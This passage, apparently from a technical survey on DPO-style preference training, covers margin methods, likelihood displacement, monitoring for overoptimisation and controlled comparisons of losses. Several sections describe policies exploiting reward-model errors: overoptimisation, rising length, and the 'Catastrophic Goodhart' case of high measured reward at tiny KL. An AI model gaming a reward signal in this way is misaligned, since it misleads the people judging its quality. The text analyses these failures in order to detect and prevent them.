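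With repeated Bradley-Terry labels, this weight does move the optimum. A label in favour of the better response occurs with probability σ(h), which cancels the weight's denominator, and the same cancellation occurs for a label against it. The average loss is then DPO with a soft label of σ(c × h), and its minimum is at βΔ = c × h. If c = 2 for a pair with a reward gap of 0.5, the target is 1. The result is a reward-difference loss that stretches small gaps and, in principle, compresses large ones.

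The compression largely fails, however, because the method sets the weight to 1 when the reward model contradicts a label by more than τ, since the weight could otherwise become enormous. According to the paper, the target is c × h for every pair, but with this safeguard that is true only below the threshold. Suppose that h = 3, τ = 2 and c = 0.5, so the target should be 1.5. Labels for the better response contribute σ(1.5) = 0.818, but labels against it contribute their full frequency of 0.047. The minimum is therefore at log(0.818/0.047), or about 2.85, which is only slightly below the original gap of 3.

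With one label per pair, the method is a ranking loss like the others, and the weights change only the speed of training. For labels that agree with the reward model, the weight is always below 2. With c = 4, the upper limit in the paper's stress test, it is at most 1.42. Labels that contradict the reward model can get a much smaller weight. With c = 4 and h = −2, it is 0.003, so the label has almost no effect on the loss. Beyond the threshold the weight returns to 1, so the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly count in full.

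This suggests another explanation for the paper's ablation results. Against the untrained Qwen model, DPO had a net win rate of 42 to 45 points. Adding only the lower weights for large gaps raised it to 48 to 52, and adding only the adjustment for small gaps raised it to 80 to 83. The paper attributes the second gain to more aggressive learning from subtle preferences. But a weight of at most 1.42 seems a weak explanation for such a large gain, and nearly removing the pairs with contradicted labels may explain more of it. A run that dropped those pairs and left the other weights at 1 would test this.

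### Margins from comparisons of comparisons

People are inconsistent when they rate how much better one answer is than another, so these ratings are an unreliable source for offsets. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, give annotators a simpler task. Each annotator sees two comparisons, say A over B and C over D, and picks the one with the stronger preference. If the annotator picks A over B, the reward gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between C and D.

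Their method, DPO-PoP, turns each answer into a training example:

1. Compute the policy's implicit reward gap on the weaker comparison.
2. Limit it to the range from 0 to a chosen maximum, and hold it fixed.
3. Use it as the offset in the DPO loss on the stronger comparison.

Without the second half of step 2, the policy could lower the loss by reversing its preference on the weaker comparison. A slowly updated copy of the policy computes the offsets to keep them from fluctuating. All implicit gaps are zero at the start of training, so the method begins as plain DPO. The offset is a lower bound on the stronger pair's implicit gap rather than a target, and the loss remains a ranking loss throughout.

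The choice of comparisons matters as much as the offsets. Chittepu and colleagues collect twice as many comparisons as there are preference pairs. If they match pairs at random, each pair appears in four comparisons on average, but the loss trains directly only on the stronger pair in each comparison. It therefore trains directly on the strongest pairs about four times, a median pair about twice and the weakest almost never. Comparing each pair with two weaker ones instead represents all pairs equally.

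The experiments trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, first with judgements derived from the dataset's scores and then with GPT-4.1 mini's judgements on 5,000 pairs. They used UltraRM, a larger reward model, to compare the results with plain DPO.

| Method | Win rate, judgements from scores | Win rate, judgements by GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Offset of 1 for every pair | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Offset from the dataset's scores | 61.3% | 56.9% |
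| Weight from the dataset's scores | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| DPO-PoP, equal representation | 57.8% | Not tested |
| DPO-PoP, random combinations | 62.4% | 62.2% |

The second and third methods use the dataset's own scores in both columns. Offsets from scores did much better than weights from the same scores, which is expected if a weight reflects only the logarithm of the reward gap. The advantage of comparative judgements over scores is clear only in the second column, where the margins of error are below 2 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rates in that setting were 11.1% and 10.4%, each with a margin of about 1.1 points.

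DPO-PoP with random combinations has an offset and a tilt towards strong preferences. Chittepu and colleagues did not test score-based offsets with the same tilt, so we can't tell from the table how much the comparative judgements contribute. UltraRM was also trained on UltraFeedback and agreed with GPT-4.1 mini on only 69% of prompts, so it may favour policies that have learned what counts as a strong preference in that dataset.

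### Margins and a scale for each prompt

Preferences can be uncertain as well as weak, for instance when a prompt is ambiguous and annotators read it in different ways. Khorasani and colleagues add a scale q for each prompt to represent this. Their offset comes from the strength that human annotators assigned to a preference, and the scale can enter in two places:

- (βΔ)/q − offset, which divides only the policy's reward gap
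- (βΔ − offset)/q, which divides the whole difference.

With an offset of 1 and q = 2, the first version sets a target of at least 2 for βΔ, while the second keeps the target at 1 but makes the loss change more gradually on either side of it. Both go inside the logistic function of the DPO loss. The derivative of the loss never changes sign in either version, so these are ranking losses too.

In the second version, a larger q weakens the push at first but also makes it fade more slowly. With β = 1 and an offset of 1, by the time plain DPO has reached a log-ratio gap of 5 on a pair that the policy can fit freely, the gap is 4.2 for q = 0.5, 6.0 for q = 1 and 8.1 for q = 2. As a side effect, the policy moves furthest on the prompts with the most uncertain preferences. This is right if the observed preference is reliable on average, because a noisier choice needs a larger reward gap to produce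 the same win rate. With a single label, this confidence looks misplaced. Short training limits the problem, and the main experiments stopped after 150 updates.

Most prompts have only one comparison, and Khorasani and colleagues prove that one comparison cannot determine q. They estimate it by pooling prompts instead:

1. Split the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups, with q = 1.
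2. Use each auxiliary policy to compute the implicit reward gaps on the group it did not see.
3. Fit a small network that predicts q from features of the prompt, within the range from 0.5 to 2 and with a geometric mean of 1.
4. Freeze the network and train the final policy.

The network assigns a large q where the auxiliary policies fell short of the offset and a small q where they exceeded it. A shortfall may reflect disagreement among people, a difficult task or a poor auxiliary policy, and the authors say they cannot separate these causes. Response length can also distort the estimate. In a constructed example, two prompts have identical offsets and identical per-token gaps, but the one with more variable response lengths gets the larger q. Dividing each log-ratio by the response's length removes this distortion.

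Their results suggest the distortion matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with strength labels. They then used a reward model to compare the trained model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with plain DPO. All four versions in the table use the annotators' strength labels as offsets.

| Log-ratios | q = 1 for every prompt | Learned q |
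|---|---|---|
| Summed over tokens | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| Averaged over tokens | 56.6% | 65.3% |

Neither change does much alone, but together they add more than 10 points. On the same prompts, the length-normalised policy with a learned q beat the one with a constant q 57.7% of the time. A different judge on AlpacaEval also preferred the learned q, with length-controlled win rates of 21.6% against 17.8%. The margin of error on the 800 prompts is about 3.4 points for each figure, but all the policies come from a single random seed, and the method uses considerably more computation than DPO because it needs auxiliary policies. A developer could instead use that computation to run plain DPO at five values of β, but nobody has yet compared the two approaches.

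## Recognising drift and overoptimisation during training

An offline loss can keep falling after the policy has begun to write worse answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this kind of failure in reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised against the second model. A DPO run has no separate reward score to compare with a gold one, so a developer has to track other quantities. The table lists them in a sensible order for checking at each of several checkpoints within the first epoch.

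| Measurement | Healthy curve | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of winners and losers | Losers fall, winners stay level or fall slowly, and both flatten | Both fall steeply and keep falling |
| KL(π_θ \|\| π_ref) on fresh samples | Rises early, then levels off | Keeps rising after the judge's score has stopped improving |
| Response length | Stays near the length of the winners | Grows at every checkpoint |
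| Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs | Rises modestly, along with the judge's score | Rises while the judge's score falls |
| Win rate from a judge not used in training | Rises, then flattens | Peaks and declines |

The first and fourth measurements need only the stored pairs. The other three need generated text, but one batch of samples per checkpoint is enough for all three.

### Log-probabilities of winners and losers

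A plot of the log-ratio gap alone doesn't show how the probability of each response changes. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has lowered the winner's log-probability by 20 and the loser's by 60. The gap is 40 and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.018, but the winner is now almost 500 million times less likely than before.

Some fall in the winners' log-probability is normal. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers often train the reference model on the winners first. If it has learned their distribution, the winners' average log-ratio is approximately −KL(π_ref || π_θ), which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference model. The toy prompt gives a similar result when the reference model writes both responses and people choose between them by the Bradley-Terry model.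 Moving to the reward-tilted policy at β = 1 then leaves the winners' average log-probability almost unchanged and lowers the losers' by 0.5 nats.

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the square root of this estimated forward KL. Win rates rose at first as the winning responses became less likely, then fell as their likelihood dropped further. A moderate fall in likelihood can therefore accompany real improvement, so the likelihood curve has to be read together with the judge's score.

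### Why the winner's probability falls

The bag-of-words policy of Fisch and colleagues shows the mechanism most simply. In the earlier example, "the cat sat" gained probability at first and was back at its starting point by a gap of about 2.9. Longer responses reach that point much sooner. Let the winner have n words, one of them "cat", and let the loser differ only in having "dog" there. If training adds a to the parameter for "cat" and subtracts a from the one for "dog", the gap is 2a. With four words in the vocabulary, the winner's log-probability changes by

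a − n log[(exp(a) + exp(−a) + 2)/4].

The first term is the gain from the single word "cat". The second is a loss at every position, because a higher probability for "cat" leaves less for the shared words. With n = 20, the loss exceeds the gain once the gap passes about 0.4, and at a gap of 1 the winner's log-probability has fallen by 0.74 nats.

Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the winner's probability, here exp(−(n − 1)a), falls throughout training on such a pair. The bound starts at 1, far above the actual probability, so the winner's probability can still rise at first.

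A real language model can raise the probability of "cat" in one position without raising it everywhere, but it has related problems. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the winners' average log-probability while the loss improves. The paper calls this benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

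To rule out complicated causes, they trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. Each prompt was a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
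| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of "Yes", so the size of the fall is a poor guide to the damage. The same thing happened with IPO, even though its target is finite.

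A language model computes a hidden state h from the text so far and scores each token by the inner product of h with that token's fixed-length vector, W. The gradient with respect to h of the gap between the winning and losing tokens' scores is W_winner − W_loser, so training moves h in that direction. This also raises the score of every other token whose vector points the same way.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the token vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −0.5) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1). Moving h by 6 in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers the score of "Never" by 6 and raises the score of "Yes" by 3. If the three tokens started with probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, "No" ends at about 30% and "Yes" at 70%. This happens because "No" and "Never" share the component that means refusal, so it cancels out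 of the difference and training moves h only along the other component.

### Refusals and similar pairs

Razin and colleagues then showed the same failure in safety training. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and had each model generate two responses per prompt. They labelled refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. DPO training on these pairs was meant to teach refusal, but it lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts.

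The starting models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. These pairs are similar to one in which "No" is preferred over "Never". Training on only these pairs reduced the refusal rate, as did training on only the pairs with two non-refusals.

For whole responses, they derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden states over the winner's tokens and H_l the sum over the loser's. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

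H_w · H_l − ||H_w||².

A high score means the two responses in a pair are similar, and computing it takes one forward pass over the dataset. The derivation treats hidden states as free parameters and sets some coefficients to 1, so it needed an empirical check. The check used training subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs around five percentiles of the score. The log-probability of the preferred responses rose on the low-scoring subsets and fell further as the percentile increased. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict the fall.

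The plain score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer than the preferred one, so it was normalised for length before the safety data was filtered. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Filtering still worked when up to 15% of the pairs were kept, but refusals fell as before when more were kept. The method therefore discards at least 85% of the data, which is a lot to lose. For a safety dataset, an easier first step is to count the pairs that contain one refusal and one non-refusal.

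Log-probabilities show whether the preferred responses have become less likely, but a developer has to sample responses to find out what the model produces instead. Monitoring should therefore also test the behaviour that the preference pairs are meant to teach.

### One equation for two probabilities

Displacement is possible because the loss constrains only the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one equation with two unknowns.

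Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination and trace it to a particular part of the DPO loss. Let p be the probability that y_1 beats y_2 and z = βΔ. Since log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z, the loss on the pair can be rearranged as

−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z) = −(p − ½)z + KL(½ || σ(z)) + log 2,

where the KL compares an even chance with the policy's implied preference. The first term pushes responses up or down according to the labels. The second is smallest when the policy treats the two responses as the reference model does, and it contains no labels. It could therefore cover any responses at all, but standard DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs.

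They prove that if this second term covers every possible response, the solution, when one exists, has well-determined probabilities. All unlabelled responses keep the same probabilities relative to each other as under the reference model. The ratio of new to old probability is higher for responses that win more than average and lower for those that lose.

Guo and colleagues' practical method, PRO, can't enumerate every text, so it treats all unlabelled responses as a single one. That response's probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled responses, so finding it takes almost no computation. They argue that fixing this total also stops the probability of any unlabelled response from growing unchecked. The protection looks weak for long text. A few labelled responses of 200 tokens have a negligible total probability, so the combined response has nearly all the probability before and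 after training, and a single gibberish string within it could take any share of that. In practice, PRO mostly holds each labelled response's own log-ratio near zero.

### Remedies that hold absolute probabilities in place

Three other methods, DPO-Positive (Pal and colleagues, 2024), Cal-DPO (Xiao and colleagues, 2024) and C-3DPO (Asadi and colleagues; also known as C2-DPO), add a term to DPO that depends on each response's log-ratio and not just on the difference between the two log-ratios. The formulas for DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO follow the summary by Asadi and colleagues, and ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the log-ratios of the winner and the loser.

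| Method | Change to the DPO loss | Effect on the winner |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-Positive | Subtracts max(0, −ℓ_w) from βΔ inside the logistic function | Resists a fall below its reference probability |
| Cal-DPO | Adds (βℓ_w − ½)² + (βℓ_l + ½)² | Pulls it towards a fixed increase |
| C-3DPO, logarithmic version | Adds λ(ℓ_w + ℓ_l)² | Must rise by as much as the loser falls |

DPO-Positive penalises displacement but does not rule it out. In the earlier example, with β = 0.1 and ℓ_w = −20, the loser's log-ratio ℓ_l would have to fall from −60 to −260 to reach the same loss of 0.018. The extra term is zero whenever the winner is at or above its reference probability, so it sets no upper limit on the gap.

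Cal-DPO sets targets for absolute rewards, but they are the same for every pair, ½ for the winner and −½ for the loser. With β = 0.1, each winner should become 148 times as likely and each loser 1/148 as likely, however close the preference was. Fixing the rewards at these values also amounts to assuming that log Z(x) is zero for every prompt, but it was 1.55 on the toy prompt with β = 1.

The logarithmic version of C-3DPO keeps the changes in the winner's and loser's log-probabilities equal and opposite, while the preference loss determines their size. This can't always be done for short answers. On the toy pair (A, B) with a gap of 1, A would have to be 0.824 and B 0.182, which sum to more than 1. A second version keeps the sum of the two probabilities constant, giving 0.655 and 0.145 and leaving C at 0.2. The winner's probability can then rise by no more than the loser's starting probability,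 which is close to zero for a long response.

Asadi and colleagues add these constraints as soft penalties, with λ = 0.0002 in their main experiments. At that weight, log-ratios of −5 and −15 together add 0.08 to the loss, whereas −20 and −60 add 1.28, so moderate displacement incurs little penalty. They aligned a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, and the logarithmic version scored higher than DPO, DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades. They did not tune λ separately for each version of their method.

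All of these methods also resist useful displacement. Asadi and colleagues themselves observe that raising the winner's probability doesn't always give the best model, and that the best results usually come from raising the probability of some unseen answers. In the earlier example from Song and colleagues, for instance, the best response was unseen. These terms also don't specify which unlabelled text should gain or lose probability.

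### KL on fresh samples and the shape of overoptimisation

To estimate KL(π_θ || π_ref), one samples responses from the current policy on held-out prompts, sums each response's token log-ratios, and averages the sums. Individual log-ratios can be negative, so a small sample from a policy near the reference model may even give a negative average. The responses with the largest log-ratios are worth saving and reading, since they show what training has made much more likely.

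Rafailov and colleagues provide the best evidence on how this KL relates to quality in offline training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset after one epoch and at four intermediate checkpoints.

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Most runs with a small β, which allows a large KL, reached their best win rate after only a quarter of the epoch. The win rate then fell as KL kept rising. A developer who evaluates only at the end of an epoch would miss the best checkpoint in such a run.

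DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO reached a lower KL at the same β and was less prone to overoptimisation, showing almost none with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The comparison at equal β is weak evidence by itself, because β means different things in the three losses, but IPO's flatter curve against KL is stronger evidence. SLiC stops widening the gap but, unlike IPO, never narrows it, which may be why it did no better than DPO.

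Model size also mattered. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values and deteriorated almost immediately. Three model sizes, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, give only weak evidence of how far the improvement continues as models grow.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curves with a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL and a and b for fitted constants, the gain in quality is

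R(d) = d(a − b log d).

The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times larger, which is about 7.4 times the KL. Under this formula, a run that peaks at 10 nats will have lost its whole gain by about 74 nats. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the data support a gain that rises and then falls, but not this formula in particular.

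The cause must differ from the one in RLHF, where the policy exploits a reward model's mistakes on new text. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the lack of coverage described earlier. In a small simulated environment with a single preference between two sequences, training with any of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, even though the policy had first learned to imitate the preferred sequence.

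Later work has confirmed the decline but suggests that pairwise comparison is not itself the cause. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that the win rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model fell substantially as DPO training continued on Anthropic's dialogue data. PRO, which also compares responses in pairs, kept the win rate level. KTO, which uses separate good and bad labels for single responses, lost 6.6 points in the same test, so losses that depend on absolute probabilities can also overoptimise.

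### Response length

Response length is the easiest early warning to measure, since it needs no judge. In the same experiment by Guo and colleagues, the DPO model's responses grew sharply longer as its win rate declined, and the KTO model's average response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6. β-DPO also produced long responses and had a low win rate in the tests by Khorasani and colleagues described earlier.

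Some growth in response length is legitimate when the preferred responses are longer because they are more complete. Their average length on the same prompts is therefore a better baseline than the reference model's. If the policy's responses are already longer than this baseline on average and still growing, the policy is probably extrapolating.

Controlling length doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length penalty and still found a hump, possibly a worse one. They also regressed the log-ratios of each model's own responses on length. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models with a smaller KL budget, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that models rely on simple features when capacity is limited. However, part of this correlation would appear even if the policy had no preference for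 length, because the log-ratio on a policy's own samples averages more than zero at every token, so longer responses have larger totals.

Total KL grows with response length. A policy whose KL from the reference model averages 0.1 nats per token has a total KL of 10 nats over 100 tokens and 20 nats over 200. Plotting KL per token next to total KL shows whether a rise in the total comes from a larger difference per token or from longer responses.

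### Held-out ranking accuracy

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive log-ratio gap, where training has favoured the winner relative to the reference model. Ranking accuracy, despite the similar name, is the share where the policy gives the winner a higher probability than the loser, regardless of the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that ranking accuracy was surprisingly low.

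Most of the public preference-tuned models the paper tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. Four 7-billion-parameter models scored between 40% and 42% on the AlpacaFarm validation set. It also calculated what a perfectly optimised policy would score, given the reference model and the share of raters who preferred each response. The median over a range of β was 93% to 99%.

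The paper reports training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. When the validation loss was at its lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening gaps on pairs already in the right order.

Let c be the loser's log-probability minus the winner's under the reference model. The policy ranks the pair correctly only if the gap Δ is at least c, so the DPO loss on the pair must be at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, this limit is 0.313 for c = 10 and 0.0067 for c = 50. If the winner is instead 10 nats more likely under the reference model (c = −10), the ranking is still correct at a loss of 1.31, nearly twice the starting value. Since c ran into the hundreds for some training pairs, the average loss is a very poor measure of how many pairs the policy ranks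 correctly.

A longer response usually has a lower probability, so a wrong ranking is often harmless. The paper does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, but comparing it with the win rate is useful for monitoring. In a DPO run with Pythia 2.8B, the two rose together while the weights were near their starting point. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. This divergence was a sign of trouble that could not be seen in the test loss, which was still improving.

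Reward accuracy is even less informative about quality. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between it and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak relationship for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss also failed to predict the win rate. Both metrics can show that training has failed to start, for instance if reward accuracy stays at 50%, but they can't be used to choose a checkpoint.

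### A judge not used in training

That choice needs a score from a judge that had no part in training. If a reward model labelled the pairs or supplied the reward gaps, the policy may have learned that model's mistakes, and the same model will then reward them. NVIDIA's controlled tests, covered in the next section, include such a failure with a learned reward. The judge can be a different reward model, a strong language model or a panel of people, as long as the comparison covers fresh responses to held-out prompts.

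The evaluation has to be large enough to detect a peak in win rate. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. With 2,000 prompts, it is about 2.2. Adjacent checkpoints can easily differ by less than that. Using the same prompts and the same opponent at every checkpoint removes part of the noise. The highest of several noisy scores is biased upwards, so the final figure for the chosen checkpoint should come from new prompts and preferably another judge.

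If the score peaks early and then falls, the simplest fix is to keep the checkpoint from the peak. A larger β or a separate KL penalty is worth trying if the peak comes so early that most of the data goes unused. If the log-probabilities of the preferred responses have also collapsed, a likely cause is pairs whose two responses are too similar, and filtering them out may help more than changing β or the KL penalty.

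### When a small KL is not enough

All these curves can look acceptable while the training reward is badly wrong, because a small KL still allows very large changes on rare responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the extreme case, in which heavy-tailed errors in the reward allow a policy to reach an arbitrarily high measured reward with an arbitrarily small KL while being no better than the reference model.

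Suppose that, among the reference model's responses, the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy could usually answer like the reference model but, with a small probability p, draw one of the responses whose error exceeds t. Those responses have an average error of 2t, so the measured reward rises by about 2tp. The KL rises by only about p log(pt²), which grows much more slowly with t than the reward does.

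| Threshold t | Share p | Rise in measured reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 200 | 0.13 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 20,000 | 0.003 |

When errors are light-tailed, a small KL limits how much the average error can rise. For example, if the error exceeds t with probability exp(−t), a policy with a KL of 0.13 can raise the average error by at most about 0.6.

The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the errors have a tail heavier than any exponential. Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, is then infinite for every β, and the KL-constrained objective has no optimum. The second is that responses with huge errors are no better than ordinary ones, since a high score would do no harm if it also indicated high quality. The third is that training can find these responses, which may be extremely rare.

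A model with a limit on response length can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards are bounded and the first assumption is never strictly true. In practice, the tail matters only over the range that training can reach. Clipping the scores helps directly. If they are clipped to between −10 and 10, changing 1% of the answers can raise the average score by at most 0.2.

Offline training covers only the responses in the dataset and similar ones, so a heavy tail in the reward appears as a few pairs with very large reward gaps. A squared difference loss would weight these pairs most heavily. A histogram of the gaps reveals these pairs before training starts. During training, the warning sign is a mean measured reward that rises mainly because of a few responses while the median and the independent judge's score stay flat. Rare cases are easy to miss, though. If one response in 10,000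 is affected, a batch of 1,000 samples has less than a 10% chance of containing any.

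## Comparing the losses under controlled conditions

Published comparisons disagree about whether fitting reward differences works better than training on rankings. In NVIDIA's controlled tests, squared reward fitting did clearly worse than DPO. In tests at Google DeepMind, it did better than DPO on skewed data and about as well on ordinary data. Judging between these findings requires looking at how each group tuned the losses, scored the results and accounted for KL.

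### What a fair comparison needs

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* how easily tuning can decide a comparison. They added a β parameter to ORPO and ASFT, which normally have none. Tuning β raised ORPO's win rate on Reddit summaries by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. After tuning, the best and worst of the eight methods they tested were only 5.4 points apart.

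The starting model also affects the comparison. ORPO and ASFT normally combine supervised and preference training in one stage. Trained that way, ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. With supervised training first, it reached 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Comparing DPO with the original ORPO would therefore mostly have measured the effect of omitting the separate supervised stage.

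Each method also needs about the same number of runs, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the best of 24 equally good settings will score about 0.7 points higher on average than the best of 6.

The judge that labelled the training pairs should also score the trained models' outputs. The comparison then measures how well a policy learns a given set of preferences under each loss, and not how well the dataset suits a benchmark. When Sun and colleagues tracked a DPO run with both the labelling reward model and MT-Bench, the reward model's scores rose clearly during training, while the MT-Bench score fluctuated too much to show a trend. However, a reward model is only a stand-in for people, so a loss may do well because the policy has fitted the reward model's quirks.

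Finally, the comparison should be at equal KL. On the earlier toy prompt, a policy that always answers A would score higher on reward alone than the reward-tilted policy, although it does worse on the full objective at β = 1. Training each method at several values of β and plotting quality against KL avoids this problem.

### One reward model as labeller and judge

Sun and colleagues built their experiment around a single reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, whose preferences counted as the truth:

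1. They fine-tuned Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 responses from a stronger model.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from real chatbot users.
3. The reward model scored the responses. The highest-scoring one became the winner and a random one the loser.
4. After preference training, the same reward model compared the policy's responses with the starting model's.

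The comparison used 1,024 user prompts to choose coefficients and checkpoints, and another 1,024 for the final test. It also included a test on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, which come from a different source. The table gives percentage win rates over the starting model. K is the number of responses per prompt. Squared fitting with K = 2 is the distilled DPO of Fisch and colleagues.

| Method | 8B, user prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, user prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
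|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 71.6 | 72.0 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KTO | 65.8 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| KL fitting, K = 2 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| KL fitting, K = 4 | 70.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Squared fitting, K = 2 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Squared fitting, K = 4 | 60.1 | 63.8 | 76.1 | 73.4 |
| KL fitting, online, K = 4 | 78.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
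| Squared fitting, online, K = 4 | 77.9 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 76.1 |

The 8B figures are averages of three runs, and most have a margin of error below 2 points. The 70B figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points between them may be noise.

The offline results don't fit well with the idea that reward differences help. On user prompts, DPO beat squared fitting by 7.2 points at 8B and 9.6 at 70B, even though squared fitting used the judge's exact scores and DPO used only which response had won. DPO also had the higher average score at 8B (5.503, against 5.448 for squared fitting and 5.284 for the starting model), so counting wins does not explain the difference.

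KL fitting, which had the same scores, roughly matched DPO, possibly because it had nearly become DPO. The paper reports searching η from 1 to 100 but does not give the selected values. At 8B, DPO had an average gain of 0.22 and a win rate of 70.5%, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 if the differences between responses are roughly normal. A reward gap of 0.4 gives a target probability of 60% with η = 1, 98% with η = 10, and practically 100% with η = 100. With a large η, most pairs would therefore have had almost the same targets as hard labels.

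The squared loss may have done poorly because it gives more weight to pairs with large reward gaps, which could have dominated the updates. The KL loss limits this effect, as shown earlier, and DPO starts by weighting every pair equally, so the explanation fits the order of the results. However, no run tested it by, for example, clipping the large gaps. Targets that were too small are probably not the cause, because the search for the squared loss went down to β = 0.003, where a reward gap of 0.4 sets a target log-ratio gap of 133.

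Using four responses instead of two made no consistent difference. With four, squared fitting at 70B came within 1.0 point of KL fitting on user prompts but was still 7.6 points behind on AlpacaEval. The choice of training prompts mattered about as much as the choice among the three best losses. When Sun and colleagues trained the 8B model with DPO on synthetic prompts, its win rate fell from 70.5% to 67.3% on user prompts and rose from 71.6% to 73.3% on AlpacaEval.

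In the online runs, KL fitting gained reward faster than squared fitting while its KL rose more slowly, so its advantage there does not come from moving further from the reference policy. KL was not plotted for the offline runs, so differences in how far the policies moved could still explain how the losses ranked offline.

### When length misleads

Fisch and colleagues tested a harder situation, in which the training pairs are a biased sample of the judge's preferences. As the judge, they trained an oracle reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, then used it to relabel every pair. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs, where "longer" meant at least 10% more tokens. From these they drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary was preferred from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points.

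All the labels in these sets agree with the oracle, and only the selection of pairs is skewed. When the longer summary wins just 20% of the time, a model can easily learn to favour shorter summaries, although the oracle generally prefers longer ones.

The policies and the learned reward models all started from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google language model. Each reward model saw only the skewed training set, never the oracle's scores. The oracle then measured how much the trained policy's summaries improved on the starting model's. The study compared six methods:

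| Method | What it fits | Separate KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and IPO | Labels | No |
| Pessimistic DPO | Labels | Yes |
| Distilled DPO | One learned reward model | No |
| Pessimistic distilled DPO | One learned reward model | Yes |
| Ensemble | Five learned reward models | Yes |

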